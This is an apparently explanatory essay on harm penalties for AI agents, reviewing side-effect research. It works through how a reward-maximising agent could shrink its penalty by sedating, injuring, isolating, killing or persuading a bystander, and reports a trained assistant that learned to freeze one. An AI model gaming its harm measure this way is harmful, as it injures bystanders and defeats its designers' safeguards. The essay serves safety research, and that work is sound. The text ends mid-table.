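# How an AI could shrink a harm penalty by disabling people or changing what they want

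## How a harm penalty counts a person, and how that count can shrink

A harm penalty is an amount that the designer of an AI system subtracts from the system's reward for the losses its actions cause to people. It is one of several methods for making an AI cautious without listing in advance everything it must not do. The designer needs a figure for each person's loss, and can base it on what the person feels, says, wants or does after the AI has acted, or on what she could do and what she cared about beforehand. If the figure depends on her later state, an AI that maximises its reward can lower the penalty either by doing less harm or by changing her. It can injure, drug or isolate her, or lead her to want less, so that the same harm counts as a smaller loss. Courts that set damages for an unconscious victim, economists who ask very poor people how satisfied they are, and engineers who build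 recommender systems have all met versions of this problem.

### Rewards, side effects and the penalty

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning. A programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the system, called an agent, can reach. Training then pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The reward function usually describes a task and leaves out nearly everything else, so training doesn't discourage damage to the rest of the world.

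On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent does not need for its objective. Her usual example is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room when it could have gone around it. Side effects can also harm people. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that drives through puddles at full speed and soaks pedestrians, which is the best policy if only travel time counts. The pedestrians are bystanders, people the car affects but does not work for. The paper also recounts a real case from South Korea, where a robot vacuum cleaner locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, mistaking it for dust.

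Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the general form of the usual remedy. At every step the agent receives

task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The baseline is a course of events for comparison, such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing, and β sets the weight of the deviation. With a suitable β the agent does better by walking round the vase, yet it can still break eggs when the task is to make an omelette. The deviation itself can be a weighted sum over "sources of value", in which each source contributes the drop in its value relative to the baseline. In that paper's own measure the sources are states of the world that the agent can still reach. Put people in their place and the result is a harm penalty:

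penalty = β × (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ)

lossᵢ = max(0, value to person *i* under the baseline − value to person *i* under the outcome)

Because of the "max", a gain counts as a loss of zero. If one neighbour gains 10 and another loses 3, the sum is 3, so the agent cannot offset the second neighbour's loss with the first one's gain. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) cuts off gains in much the same way in one of its schemes for rewarding an agent according to other agents' prospects.

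In an invented example, a woman can spend her afternoon on a walk, which she values at 6, or with a book, which she values at 4. A delivery robot in her building gets a reward of 5 if it stacks its crates against her front door. If it blocks the door, she reads instead of walking and loses 2. With the penalty weight β set at 1, blocking the door nets the robot 5 − 2 = 3, so it blocks the door. With β at 3, blocking would net 5 − 6 = −1, so the robot stacks the crates somewhere else. A larger β therefore protects her more but hinders the robot's work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the range of useful weights can be narrow. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

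Current research on AI agents built from large language models uses penalties of this kind. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another, including "trap" favours that can damage the work of an absent team. Penalising favours that harmed the absent team cut the rate of harm among trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the safety came from agents helping each other less.

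In that setting, harm means something a program can check, such as broken code. For a person, the designer has to define "value". Krakovna said on AXRP that it is probably impossible to build a useful measure of impact without assuming anything about what people want. A penalty for losses to people must include some information about their preferences or options, and an agent can distort that information.

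### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

The loss formula closely follows a definition of harm from moral philosophy. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, take up the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted one: an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the action, so the definition needs a causal model that can answer "what if" questions. Given such a model, they define the harm of an action as the expected value of

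max(0, U under the default action − U under the action taken)

Here U is the person's utility, which measures how well things go by her own preferences. The expectation averages over what might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. Their agent then maximises U − λ × harm, where λ, its "harm aversion", plays the same role as β.

The leading example from Richens and colleagues compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, so an agent that looks only at outcomes has no basis for choosing between them. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while treatment 1's is zero. Using a model of the antipsychotic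 drug aripiprazole built from trial data, Richens and colleagues also found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the benefit by only 2%.

They also prove, under mild conditions, that any objective computed from observed outcomes alone will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. A tally of complaints is one such objective. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) later applies the comparison to the harm an AI expects from a decision, measured against a default decision, and argues that outsiders can roughly estimate this harm from the AI's behaviour.

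The definition assumes two things that may not hold for a harm penalty meant to protect bystanders. The first is that a single utility function scores both the actual afternoon and the imagined one. If the designer instead reads the woman's preferences after the robot has acted, the robot can change the preferences used for scoring as well as the afternoon itself. The second is that the agent works for the person it might harm, as it does in the medical cases. There the patient's utility appears in the objective twice, as the quantity to maximise and inside the penalty, so a system that drugged its patient into a stupor would score worse even with λ at zero. But the robot's reward comes from crates, so only the penalty takes account of the interests of the woman at the door.

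### Killing and partial removal

If the penalty sums losses over the people alive after the action, killing the woman removes her loss from the sum. To prevent this, the designer can decide whom to count before the AI acts and assign death a value of zero or less. Under this rule, killing the woman counts as the loss of an afternoon worth 6 and of every later afternoon. The rule doesn't help with a penalty based on complaints, because dead people can't complain.

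Partial removal can happen even when the list of people is correct. The woman stays alive and in the sum, but the agent changes her so that her entry shrinks. Two of the four ways to do this are disabling her and sedating her. If the agent disables her, for instance by injuring her legs, a blocked door no longer prevents her from doing anything she could otherwise have done, and a penalty that counts thwarted attempts to go out falls to zero because she stops trying. Sedating her removes every signal at once, since a drugged woman feels no frustration, voices none and tries nothing.

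Isolating a person can keep her feelings and wishes from affecting the penalty without changing them. An AI could do this by locking her in a room without a telephone, but it could also do it through conversation. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual study of chatbots and other systems that people treat as friends or partners, gives the example of a companion that jealously discourages its user from seeing other people. If she sees fewer people, fewer can witness her losses. Isolation that amounts to confinement is also a form of incapacitation, like injury and sedation, because it takes away her ability to act.

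The fourth route is to change what she wants. Her body, options and voice stay intact, but she values the walk less. Ethicists disagree about whether she has then lost anything. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay on changing people's attitudes against their will, discusses views on which satisfying a preference that someone already has is good, while creating a new preference in order to satisfy it has no value in itself. On such views, a woman can be worse off after a robot talks her out of her walks, however content she is. A related worry concerns adaptive preferences, which people form because better options are or seem out of reach.

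### The woman at the door, measured three ways

A designer could measure the woman's loss in at least three ways. The first is reported frustration, which is the gap between the option she now most prefers and the one she ends up with, counted only to the extent that she voices it. The second is the value she has lost according to her pre-action preferences, those she held before the robot did anything to her. The third ignores preferences and counts how many of her original two options she has lost. The table gives all three for a single afternoon.

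| What the robot does | Reported frustration | Value lost, by pre-action preferences | Options lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the door | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blocks the door and sedates her | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Blocks the door and persuades her that walks are worth 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Locks her up with no book and no way to complain | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Persuades her only, and leaves the door open | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Kills her and drops her from the sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

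With reported frustration as the loss and β at 1, the robot nets 3 if it only blocks the door and the full 5 if it also sedates her. Persuading her while leaving the door open earns nothing, since the robot has stacked no crates. But blocking the door nets more if the robot also sedates her, persuades her or locks her in behind the crates, and the penalty is the same in all three cases. A higher β makes this worse because it raises the penalty for blocking the door alone and leaves the penalty at zero if the robot also sedates her.

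The other two measures reverse the order, so the robot does best to block the door and otherwise leave her alone. By her pre-action preferences, the penalty for sedation is 6, which leaves the robot with a score of −1. By the option count, the penalty is 2 and the score is 3, compared with 4 for blocking alone. The margin is smaller on the option count, which treats losing a favourite walk and losing a second-best book as equal. Neither measure fixes the problem in the last row, which comes from the list of people.

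The two better measures give different results in the row for persuasion alone, because a penalty on lost options misses persuasion that leaves the options open. The door is still open and the book is still on the shelf, so the count of lost options is zero. But the woman now thinks a walk is worth only 1, so she stays in and reads. By the preferences she held that morning, her afternoon was worth 4 when it could have been worth 6.

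Under both of the better measures, blocking the door causes the same loss whether or not the robot also persuades the woman to stop wanting her walk. The loss is 2 in value and 1 in options. Blocking has already taken the walk away, so persuading her adds no further loss. Persuasion therefore doesn't lower the penalty, which is an improvement over reported frustration, but it doesn't raise it either. Any small advantage from outside the penalty would be enough to favor persuading her. For example, if a woman who still wants her walk sometimes pushes the crates aside and a persuaded one does not, the robot has a reason to persuade her and no added penalty to deter it.

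### Ten days, and a baseline that resets

The importance of the baseline is hard to see in an example that covers a single afternoon. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. With a starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized for any difference from the world as it was when the agent was switched on, including changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one of their small test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, and the penalty leads the agent to take the dish off the belt before the diner can eat it. Under the same baseline, the delivery robot would be penalized if a cold kept the woman indoors.

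An inaction baseline compares the present with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start. This removes the reason to interfere but can introduce another fault, called offsetting. In a second test world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt, then puts it back so that it breaks, because it would have broken had the agent done nothing. A penalty that counts only people's losses largely avoids this fault, since someone who is better off than under the baseline has lost nothing.

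The third, the stepwise baseline, is reset at every step to what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty therefore counts each change once, when the agent makes it. This stops the trick with the vase, but whatever the agent has already done to a person also becomes part of the baseline for later steps.

Suppose the robot's job lasts ten days, with fresh crates to stack each morning. The baseline resets daily, and the penalty covers only the day of the action. Blocking the door each morning while the woman is awake adds a penalty of 2 per day, or 20 in total. Permanently sedating her adds 6 on the first day. From the second day on, the penalty compares a sedated woman behind a blocked door with a sedated woman behind an open one, so the loss is zero. The robot therefore gets a lower total penalty by sedating her, even when the penalty uses her pre-action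 preferences, which seemed to rule this out. Counting her options instead also favors sedation, with a total penalty of 2 against 10 for blocking.

The other routes carry an even smaller penalty. A painless injury that stops her from walking adds 2 on the first day and nothing later, and so does lasting persuasion. Storing her original preferences doesn't change the result for persuasion. On the second day, a persuaded woman would stay in with her book whether or not there were crates at the door, so the block makes no difference by either her old or new preferences. Counting options works better in this case, because the block removes the option of walking every day, whatever she thinks of walks, so persuading her doesn't reduce the robot's penalty.

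| Robot's plan (it also blocks the door daily) | Penalty covers one day | Penalty covers all ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing else to her | 20 | 20 |
| Sedates her permanently on day one | 6 | 60 |
| Stops her walking by injury on day one | 2 | 20 |
| Persuades her for good on day one | 2 | 20 |

In the right-hand column, the penalty counts effects further into the future and measures lost value by the preferences she had before the action. The baseline still resets, but the day-one penalty for the sedative is 60 because it includes everything the sedative will do over ten days. Blocking stays at 20 because each block lasts only a day. Injury and persuasion rise to 20, the same as blocking. The injury would get a larger penalty than ten days of blocking only if the penalty also counted the damage to her legs after the job ends.

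Krakovna and colleagues recommend a repair of this kind, called an "inaction rollout". It uses a model of the world to project events forwards from the state after the action and from the baseline, and the penalty compares the two projections. If the job lasts *T* days and the penalty covers *h* of them, the penalty is 6*h* for sedation and 2*T* for blocking, so sedation has the lower penalty whenever *h* is less than a third of *T*. In the ten-day case, a three-day projection is too short, because the penalty is 18 for sedation and 20 for blocking, but a four-day projection is long enough. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, raises the general difficulty that the projection has to be long enough to catch delayed effects, because the penalty misses any that arrive after it ends.

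Even with a long window, a stepwise penalty can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows this with another door example. An agent must go to the shop and opens the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase when the agent opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the expected outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it.

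The drugged woman is in the same position as the vase. Suppose an antidote exists. Under the resetting baseline with a ten-day view, the robot receives a penalty of 60 on day one, and waking her on day two removes none of it. Once awake, she can lose her walk again, and blocking it for eight more days would add 16, so the penalty discourages the robot from waking her. With a baseline fixed at the start, waking her on day two and continuing to block her walk would bring a penalty of 6 for the first day and 2 for each of the other nine. That totals 24, compared with 60 for leaving her asleep. For reasons like these, Krakovna and her co-authors gave up the resetting, or "stepwise", baseline in the 2020 paper and recommended one fixed at the start.

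*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) still uses a comparison that restarts from each new state and covers a single step, the same structure that kept the penalty for sedation small. It learns treatment policies from an objective that subtracts, at each time step, a penalty proportional to the share of patients in the current state who would do worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. In the paper's toy example, operating on four patients in both of two rounds gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half the cases. Switching to medication in the second round gives 29 and halves the rate of harm. In the clinic, the rest of the objective discourages policies that exploit the restarting comparison, because it adds up the patients' own later outcomes and a policy that ruined those outcomes would score badly. A designer who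 used the penalty to protect bystanders would lose this safeguard, because the objective would not include the bystanders' later outcomes.

A moving baseline can lead to bad choices even when nobody tampers with the people. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine doctors who replace the current tuberculosis treatment whenever a new one helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics pass this test against no treatment, and weak antibiotics pass it against strong ones. Yet between two thirds and five sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so going back to no treatment also passes, which completes a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud would rank treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a cycle and which rates all three options equally in their example. But expected utility also rates the two treatments of Richens and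 colleagues equally, though one of them kills people who would have lived. Measuring the size of each person's loss against one fixed baseline also avoids the cycle, because each option then has a single total.

Papers differ on what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, and point out that doing nothing is not safe for an agent driving a car on a motorway. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent whatever happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent is held responsible only for what it causes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the baseline in the side-effects literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of performance.

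For bystanders, the choice of baseline can decide whether there is a loss. Suppose the robot also brings the woman her medicine, without which she would be too ill to walk or read. Compared with inaction, she has lost nothing if the robot delivers the medicine and blocks the door. Knox and colleagues use a test that catches such cases. Under it, an AI companion harms someone who is worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm using a default level of utility. Blocking the door and leaving her to read for the afternoon could count as harm if that level is 6, but not if it is 4.

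A fixed baseline also becomes harder to estimate the longer it runs. Lindner and colleagues note that in a world sensitive to small disturbances, any action soon leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have produced. After ten days, it is fairly easy to estimate how the woman would have spent her afternoons without the robot, but after ten years she might have moved house or lost her taste for walking even if the robot had never been there, and calculating the penalty would require estimating those changes too.

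## A learning agent rewarded for other agents' prospects

Besides a baseline to compare a person's situation with, the designer needs a number for how good each situation is. Most early methods for avoiding side effects measured how the AI's actions changed what the AI itself could still do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues at the University of Toronto instead rewarded a learning agent according to how much reward the other agents in its environment could expect once it had finished. This is probably the clearest example of a penalty computed from other agents' values, and the equations are short enough to work out by hand how they treat sedation, injury and persuasion.

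### What a penalty on the AI's own abilities misses

Three earlier methods track the AI's own abilities. Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and her co-authors, measures the average drop in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, penalises actions that change how well the agent could score on a set of extra reward functions, which were random in some tests. The future-tasks method rewards the agent for staying able to complete tasks it might receive later.

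Krakovna and colleagues define a future task as reaching one particular state, and treat every state as an equally likely goal. If the agent needs *n* steps to get there, the task is worth γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. As a baseline, they imagine a reference agent that has followed the default course of action so far and needs *n′* steps. The agent gets credit only when both have arrived, so in a world without chance the task is worth the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The agent gets no extra credit for making a state easier to reach than it would have been by default. The incentives match those of relative reachability, which imposes a penalty of max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ) for each state.

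Both step counts measure the AI's distance from a state. Suppose the delivery robot locks the woman into her flat and keeps the key. By default, the robot was 10 steps from a state in which she is out on her walk. Now it is 11 steps away, because it would have to unlock the door first. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for that state is about 0.009. The woman, however, can't reach the state at all. If she had also been 10 steps away, using her steps in the formula would give a penalty of 0.904, a hundred times as much. Sedating her would get a similarly small penalty if the robot had an antidote in its cupboard.

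A permanent injury shows up more clearly because the robot can no longer reach any state in which she walks. But those states count no more than states that differ only in where the crates are. Attainable utility preservation registers the injury if one of the extra reward functions depends on her legs, or if the injury makes the robot's own goals easier or harder to reach.

In a simulated kitchen, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared three agents: one with an ordinary reward, one whose reward also counted its own future tasks, and one whose reward counted the next cook's prospects. The table gives the extra steps taken by the acting agent, then by the next cook, beyond what each would have needed if it had started in the original kitchen and ignored the other.

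| Test | Ordinary reward | Own future tasks | Next cook's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the fridge | 0 / cannot finish | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Cleaning up peanut | 0 / cannot finish | 1 / cannot finish | 2 / 0 |
| Putting back the salt | 0 / cannot finish | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Preheating the oven | 0 / 0 | 1 / −2 | 1 / −2 |

The second row is closest to the case of a disabled bystander. The next cook has a peanut allergy, and cleaning the kitchen takes one step while disinfecting it takes two. The agent that considers only its own future has no allergy, so it cleans without disinfecting and leaves. In the salt test, the acting agent is tall and may put the shaker on a top shelf that the next cook is slow to reach. The agent in the middle column used a simplified future-tasks method with no baseline. A baseline would not have helped with the peanut traces, because the traces never reduced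 that agent's own abilities.

### The reward and its variants

The Toronto proposal relies on value functions. An agent's value function V gives, for each state, the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its usual policy. In the basic setting, the acting agent works alone until it reaches a terminal state, which it can never leave and which yields no further reward. Only then do the others act, each following a fixed policy. The acting agent need not know exactly what they want. The designer supplies a list of possible value functions with a probability P(V) for each, and these can belong to different people or represent rival guesses about one person. On its last step the agent receives

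α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ P(V) · V(final state)

and on every earlier step only the first term. (The full equation also discounts the second term, but the experiments used no discounting.) The group calls α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". With α₂ at zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

This reward pays the agent for helping as well as for not harming. To count only decreases, the group replaces V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(starting state). That is the same as

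V(starting state) − max(0, V(starting state) − V(final state))

and the agent cannot change the first term. What remains is the harm penalty of the previous section, with the starting state as the baseline and α₂ in the place of β.

Two further versions replace the average with a minimum. One uses whichever possible value function rates the final state lowest, as a guard against rare disasters. The other multiplies each agent's expected value by that agent's caring coefficient and rewards the acting agent according to the lowest result, so that it looks after whoever is worst off. In this second version, a larger coefficient makes the acting agent prioritize someone more if their expected value is negative, but less if it is positive, because doubling the coefficient turns −10 into −20 and 10 into 20.

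The group compared several versions in a small world where six agents take turns playing with a doll. Under the average version, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case version, it shortens the trip for whoever is farthest away. Under the decreases-only version, it puts the doll back where it was, since any move would make things worse for one of the six. An agent that values only its own future tasks leaves the doll by its own door.

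A version for agents that act at the same time uses reward functions instead of value functions. At every step the acting agent receives

α₁ × own reward + Σ αᵢ × (expected reward of agent *i* at that step)

The last variant rewards the acting agent for finishing in a state from which other agents can start their own skills. It represents each skill as an "option", a ready-made routine that an agent can start from a given set of states. In the test, five agents need a key to fetch parcels from a mail room, but they have access to different rooms. With α₂ at 1, the acting agent leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. At 5 it walks to a room open to four, and at 25 it goes all the way to the common area. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) takes a related approach to automated planning, defining negative side effects by how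 they affect other agents' agency.

### Craft World

The group's main test world, Craft World, is a grid inspired by Minecraft. Agents collect wood and a hammer, take them to a factory and make a box. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. Each step lowers an agent's reward by 1. In the test of the simultaneous version, the second agent follows a fixed routine, and if the key is missing, it waits at a storage point for someone to return the key. If it never makes its box, its reward drops by another 100.

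| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the acting agent does | Acting agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The two thresholds follow from the scores. Returning the key lowers the acting agent's score by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Waiting lowers the acting agent's score by a further 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ is above 1. In the version where the agents take turns, a high weight leads the first agent to carry extra materials to the factory for the second, which lowers its own score by 12, and the average reward of the two falls.

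The good result depends on the penalty of 100 for an unfinished task. Without it, the second agent would score −23 when locked out, presumably because the count stops soon after the acting agent leaves. That is better than the −33 or −25 it scores when it makes its box. With only step penalties, the acting agent would therefore keep the key at every weight, because both agents would score better that way. This is arithmetic on the published scores, not an experiment that the group ran, but it shows how easily a reward based on someone's penalties can count blocking their goal as a benefit to them.

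### Moving a bystander to a state that scores zero

Agents in Craft World cannot injure, sedate or remove one another. The following is derived from the equations and is not a result in the paper.

Suppose the second agent is 25 steps from finishing its box, so its value is −25. The acting agent can leave it alone, delay it, trap it where it keeps trying and gets a negative reward at each step, or move it to a state where it does nothing and gets zero reward from then on. With α₂ at 1 and no discounting, the part of the acting agent's reward that depends on the second agent changes as follows.

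| What the acting agent does to the second agent | Second agent's later reward | Change if the reward counts all effects | Change if it counts only decreases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| Delays it by 8 steps | −33 | −8 | −8 |
| Traps it for 100 steps | −100 | −75 | −75 |
| Moves it to a zero-reward state | 0 | +25 | 0 |

The third column applies to both the simultaneous version and the basic expected-value version. Since every step has a negative reward, the best possible score is zero, and an agent that takes no more steps gets it at once. The acting agent gains by removing the second agent whenever doing so lowers its own reward by less than 25. Under these rewards, it incurs a penalty for an injury that leaves a person struggling but earns a bonus for a sedative that stops her from trying. The worst-off version has the same fault. If two bystanders have values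 of −40 and −25, removing the first raises the minimum to −25.

Krakovna and colleagues have a formal test for this. They set the task reward to zero and check whether any behaviour would then score higher than the default course of action. If so, the extra reward gives the agent an incentive to interfere. The expected-value reward fails the test because removing the second agent scores 25 more than doing nothing. The decreases-only reward passes as long as nobody would become worse off under the default, because no outcome can score above the starting state.

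But that neutrality holds only if the agent has no other reason to harm the bystander. Suppose the acting agent's task requires it to keep the key for a while, which delays the second agent by 8 steps. Under the decreases-only reward, the acting agent loses 8 if it only causes the delay, but nothing if it also moves the second agent to a zero-reward state. Similarly, when the delivery robot's penalty measured reported frustration, the robot did better by sedating the woman it had blocked in.

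The penalty of 100 for an unfinished task would reverse the result only if the program also applied it to a removed agent. Giving a reward of 100 for a finished box is safer. A removed agent never receives the reward, so the second agent's value is 75 if left alone and 0 if removed, without a special rule. Even then, removing anyone whose expected total is below zero improves their score. A bystander's total would be below zero if the measure recorded her pain and little else.

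Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, observed something similar in a trained agent, though the incentive came from the agent's own reward. Their robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random, and in a collision either can harm the other. The robot earns 1 for each step it survives, and a harmed cat leaves the room. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which removed the only danger to their survival. The researchers then had the robot imagine changing places with the cat, estimate its own prospects there, and average them with its actual prospects. Robots that gave the cat more weight learned more slowly, but eventually survived without harming it.

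The positive reward for each step helps in this case, because a robot in the cat's place has something to lose. But the robot imagines swapping only positions, and it judges the new position by its own past experience. If it imagined itself in a sedated woman's place, it would still picture itself able to get up and leave, unless the designer made it take on her condition too.

The skills variant can handle sedation better, but only if the conditions for starting a routine include the person's health. A drugged woman then can't start any of her routines, so the acting agent loses credit for all of them. In the mail-room test, the group wrote these conditions by hand, and they differed only in which rooms each agent could enter. Under conditions like those, a sedated agent would still count as able to fetch its parcel.

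### Fixed values and values inferred again

The equations handle persuasion better, provided the designer chooses the value functions before the AI acts and keeps them fixed. The stored functions then work like the preferences the woman had before the AI acted, so talking her out of her walks doesn't make a blocked door count for less.

However, a value function also depends on a policy, and the Toronto group keeps the other agents' policies fixed. If the robot persuades her but leaves the door open, the stored function is still based on her taking her walk, so it doesn't include the loss when she stays in. To include that loss, the designer would have to keep her old reward function but update the prediction of what she will do.

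The 2021 paper leaves open where the value functions should come from, but mentions observing the environment, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) suggest a variant of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. If the designer does this once, before the robot starts, the robot cannot influence the values. If the system repeats the inference while the robot is running, it learns from behaviour the robot has already influenced, so the robot can lower its penalty in a way that fixed values had prevented. The persuaded woman picks the book even when the door is open, so the system concludes that she prefers books and that blocking the door does her no harm. The sedated woman does nothing, which fits a reward function under which no action is worth taking.

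### Changing what a person knows

An AI can also worsen someone's prospects by changing her beliefs, without changing her body, options or wishes. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith call such changes to beliefs epistemic side effects. An AI might give someone a false belief, move her things without telling her where, or reveal a truth that leads her to do something harmful.

To include these effects, they replace V(*s*) with V(*h*, *s*), where *h* is the history of what the person has observed and *s* is the actual state of the world. Both are needed because she chooses her next action based on what she has seen, but its result depends on the actual state. In their tests, a robot cooks in a kitchen, and then a person comes in who did not watch the robot and cannot see into closed cupboards. The robots they compare include one with an ordinary reward and one whose value functions wrongly assume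 that the person can see everything.

In one test, a sign warns of a wet floor. Both comparison robots knock it over, and the person slips and loses 10. The robot that takes her observations into account takes 2 extra steps to walk around the sign. In another test, the robot has borrowed items from two cupboards. The observation-aware robot takes 4 extra steps to put everything back where the person expects it. The robot with an ordinary reward leaves everything in one cupboard. If the person then needs the dishes, she loses 7 if she searches both cupboards and never finds them if she checks only one.

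In the last test, the robot closes a cupboard so that the person doesn't notice some expired food inside. She couldn't tell by looking that it had expired, so if she saw it she would eat it, fall ill and lose 8 in all. The robot helps her here by keeping her ignorant, and the same reward would favour ignorance whenever the value functions predict that she would use information badly. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward cannot directly penalise false beliefs. It counts them only as far as they lower the person's expected reward. If the delivery robot falsely tells the woman that it is raining, she stays in and loses 2, but if it has already blocked her door, the lie adds no more to the penalty than persuasion did.

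The same paper also slightly changes the decreases-only rule. The 2021 version caps each value function at its starting level and then averages the results, whereas the 2023 version averages first. With one person in the kitchen, averaging first lets a gain under one guess about her wishes offset a loss under another. If the value functions belonged to different people, one person's gain could cancel another's loss, which the 2021 version prevents.

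### Stated limits and later work

The Toronto group lists several limits of its approach. People don't wait for an AI to finish before they act, although a household robot that works while the residents are out comes close. If the value functions are wrong, the agent could do harm while its designers believe it is being considerate. Different people's rewards may also be on very different scales, so that one person's losses outweigh another's, and there is no obvious way to choose coefficients that correct for this. A designer with bad intentions could set the coefficients so that the agent tries to make others worse off.

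The basic reward can also give the agent a reason never to finish, since the term for other people arrives only at the end. The group proves that the best policy finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and finishing is always possible, because the rewards for endless steps would then add up to negative infinity. With a discount factor of 0.99, though, endless steps at −1 each add up to only −100, so an agent that expected a final term worse than −100 would get more reward by never finishing.

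*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the same approach as a way for an AI to respect people with differing values. It keeps the expected-value, worst-case, decreases-only and skills versions, and leaves out the simultaneous one. It also suggests giving larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns. The expected-value version still rewards moving someone from a negative value to zero, and larger coefficients for the worst off would increase that reward.

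*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages the negative changes an action causes in several value functions. Its baseline restarts at each step, so it has the same weakness that favoured sedation in the ten-day example.

In all of these designs, the designer sets the weight on others. *HarvestBench* (2026) instead tries to measure that weight in agents built from large language models. The agents play a game in which avoiding harm to animals uses up fuel, and the harm is never mentioned in their stated objectives. The benchmark records how much fuel they will use to avoid killing the animals.

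## An AI assistant that freezes a bystander

No agent in Craft World could disable another, so the incentive to sedate there can only be calculated. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants in a simulated world. Each assistant helped one simulated person, the user, while a second, the bystander, pursued its own goals on the same floor. In some tests the assistant could freeze the bystander for a few steps at a time, and it learned to do so even when its reward depended only on the user.

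Outside simulations, many assistants also work for one person among several. Yang and colleagues describe a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate their work. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built from large language models, calls such bystanders "non-users". An assistant often doesn't know what bystanders want, so Yang and colleagues measured bystanders' losses with a quantity that can be calculated without knowing anyone's goals.

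### Empowerment, in bits

That quantity is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next, using the mutual information between the two:

mutual information = H(later state) − H(later state, given her actions)

H stands for entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If she ends up in the same place whatever she does, her actions carry no information about the future and the result is zero.

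The original definition takes the highest value that any way of choosing actions could produce. In a world without chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states she can reach (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*). In the paper's ten-by-ten maze, the values for five steps range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares).

Suppose a woman on a grid can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. A step into a wall or a box leaves her where she is. The table covers one step ahead.

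| Her situation | Squares she can reach | Highest possible empowerment | Empowerment given how she behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, makes all five moves equally often | 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| A box on one side, same behaviour | 4 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| In a corner, with boxes on both open sides | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen on the open floor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open floor, always steps east | 5 | 2.32 | 0 |

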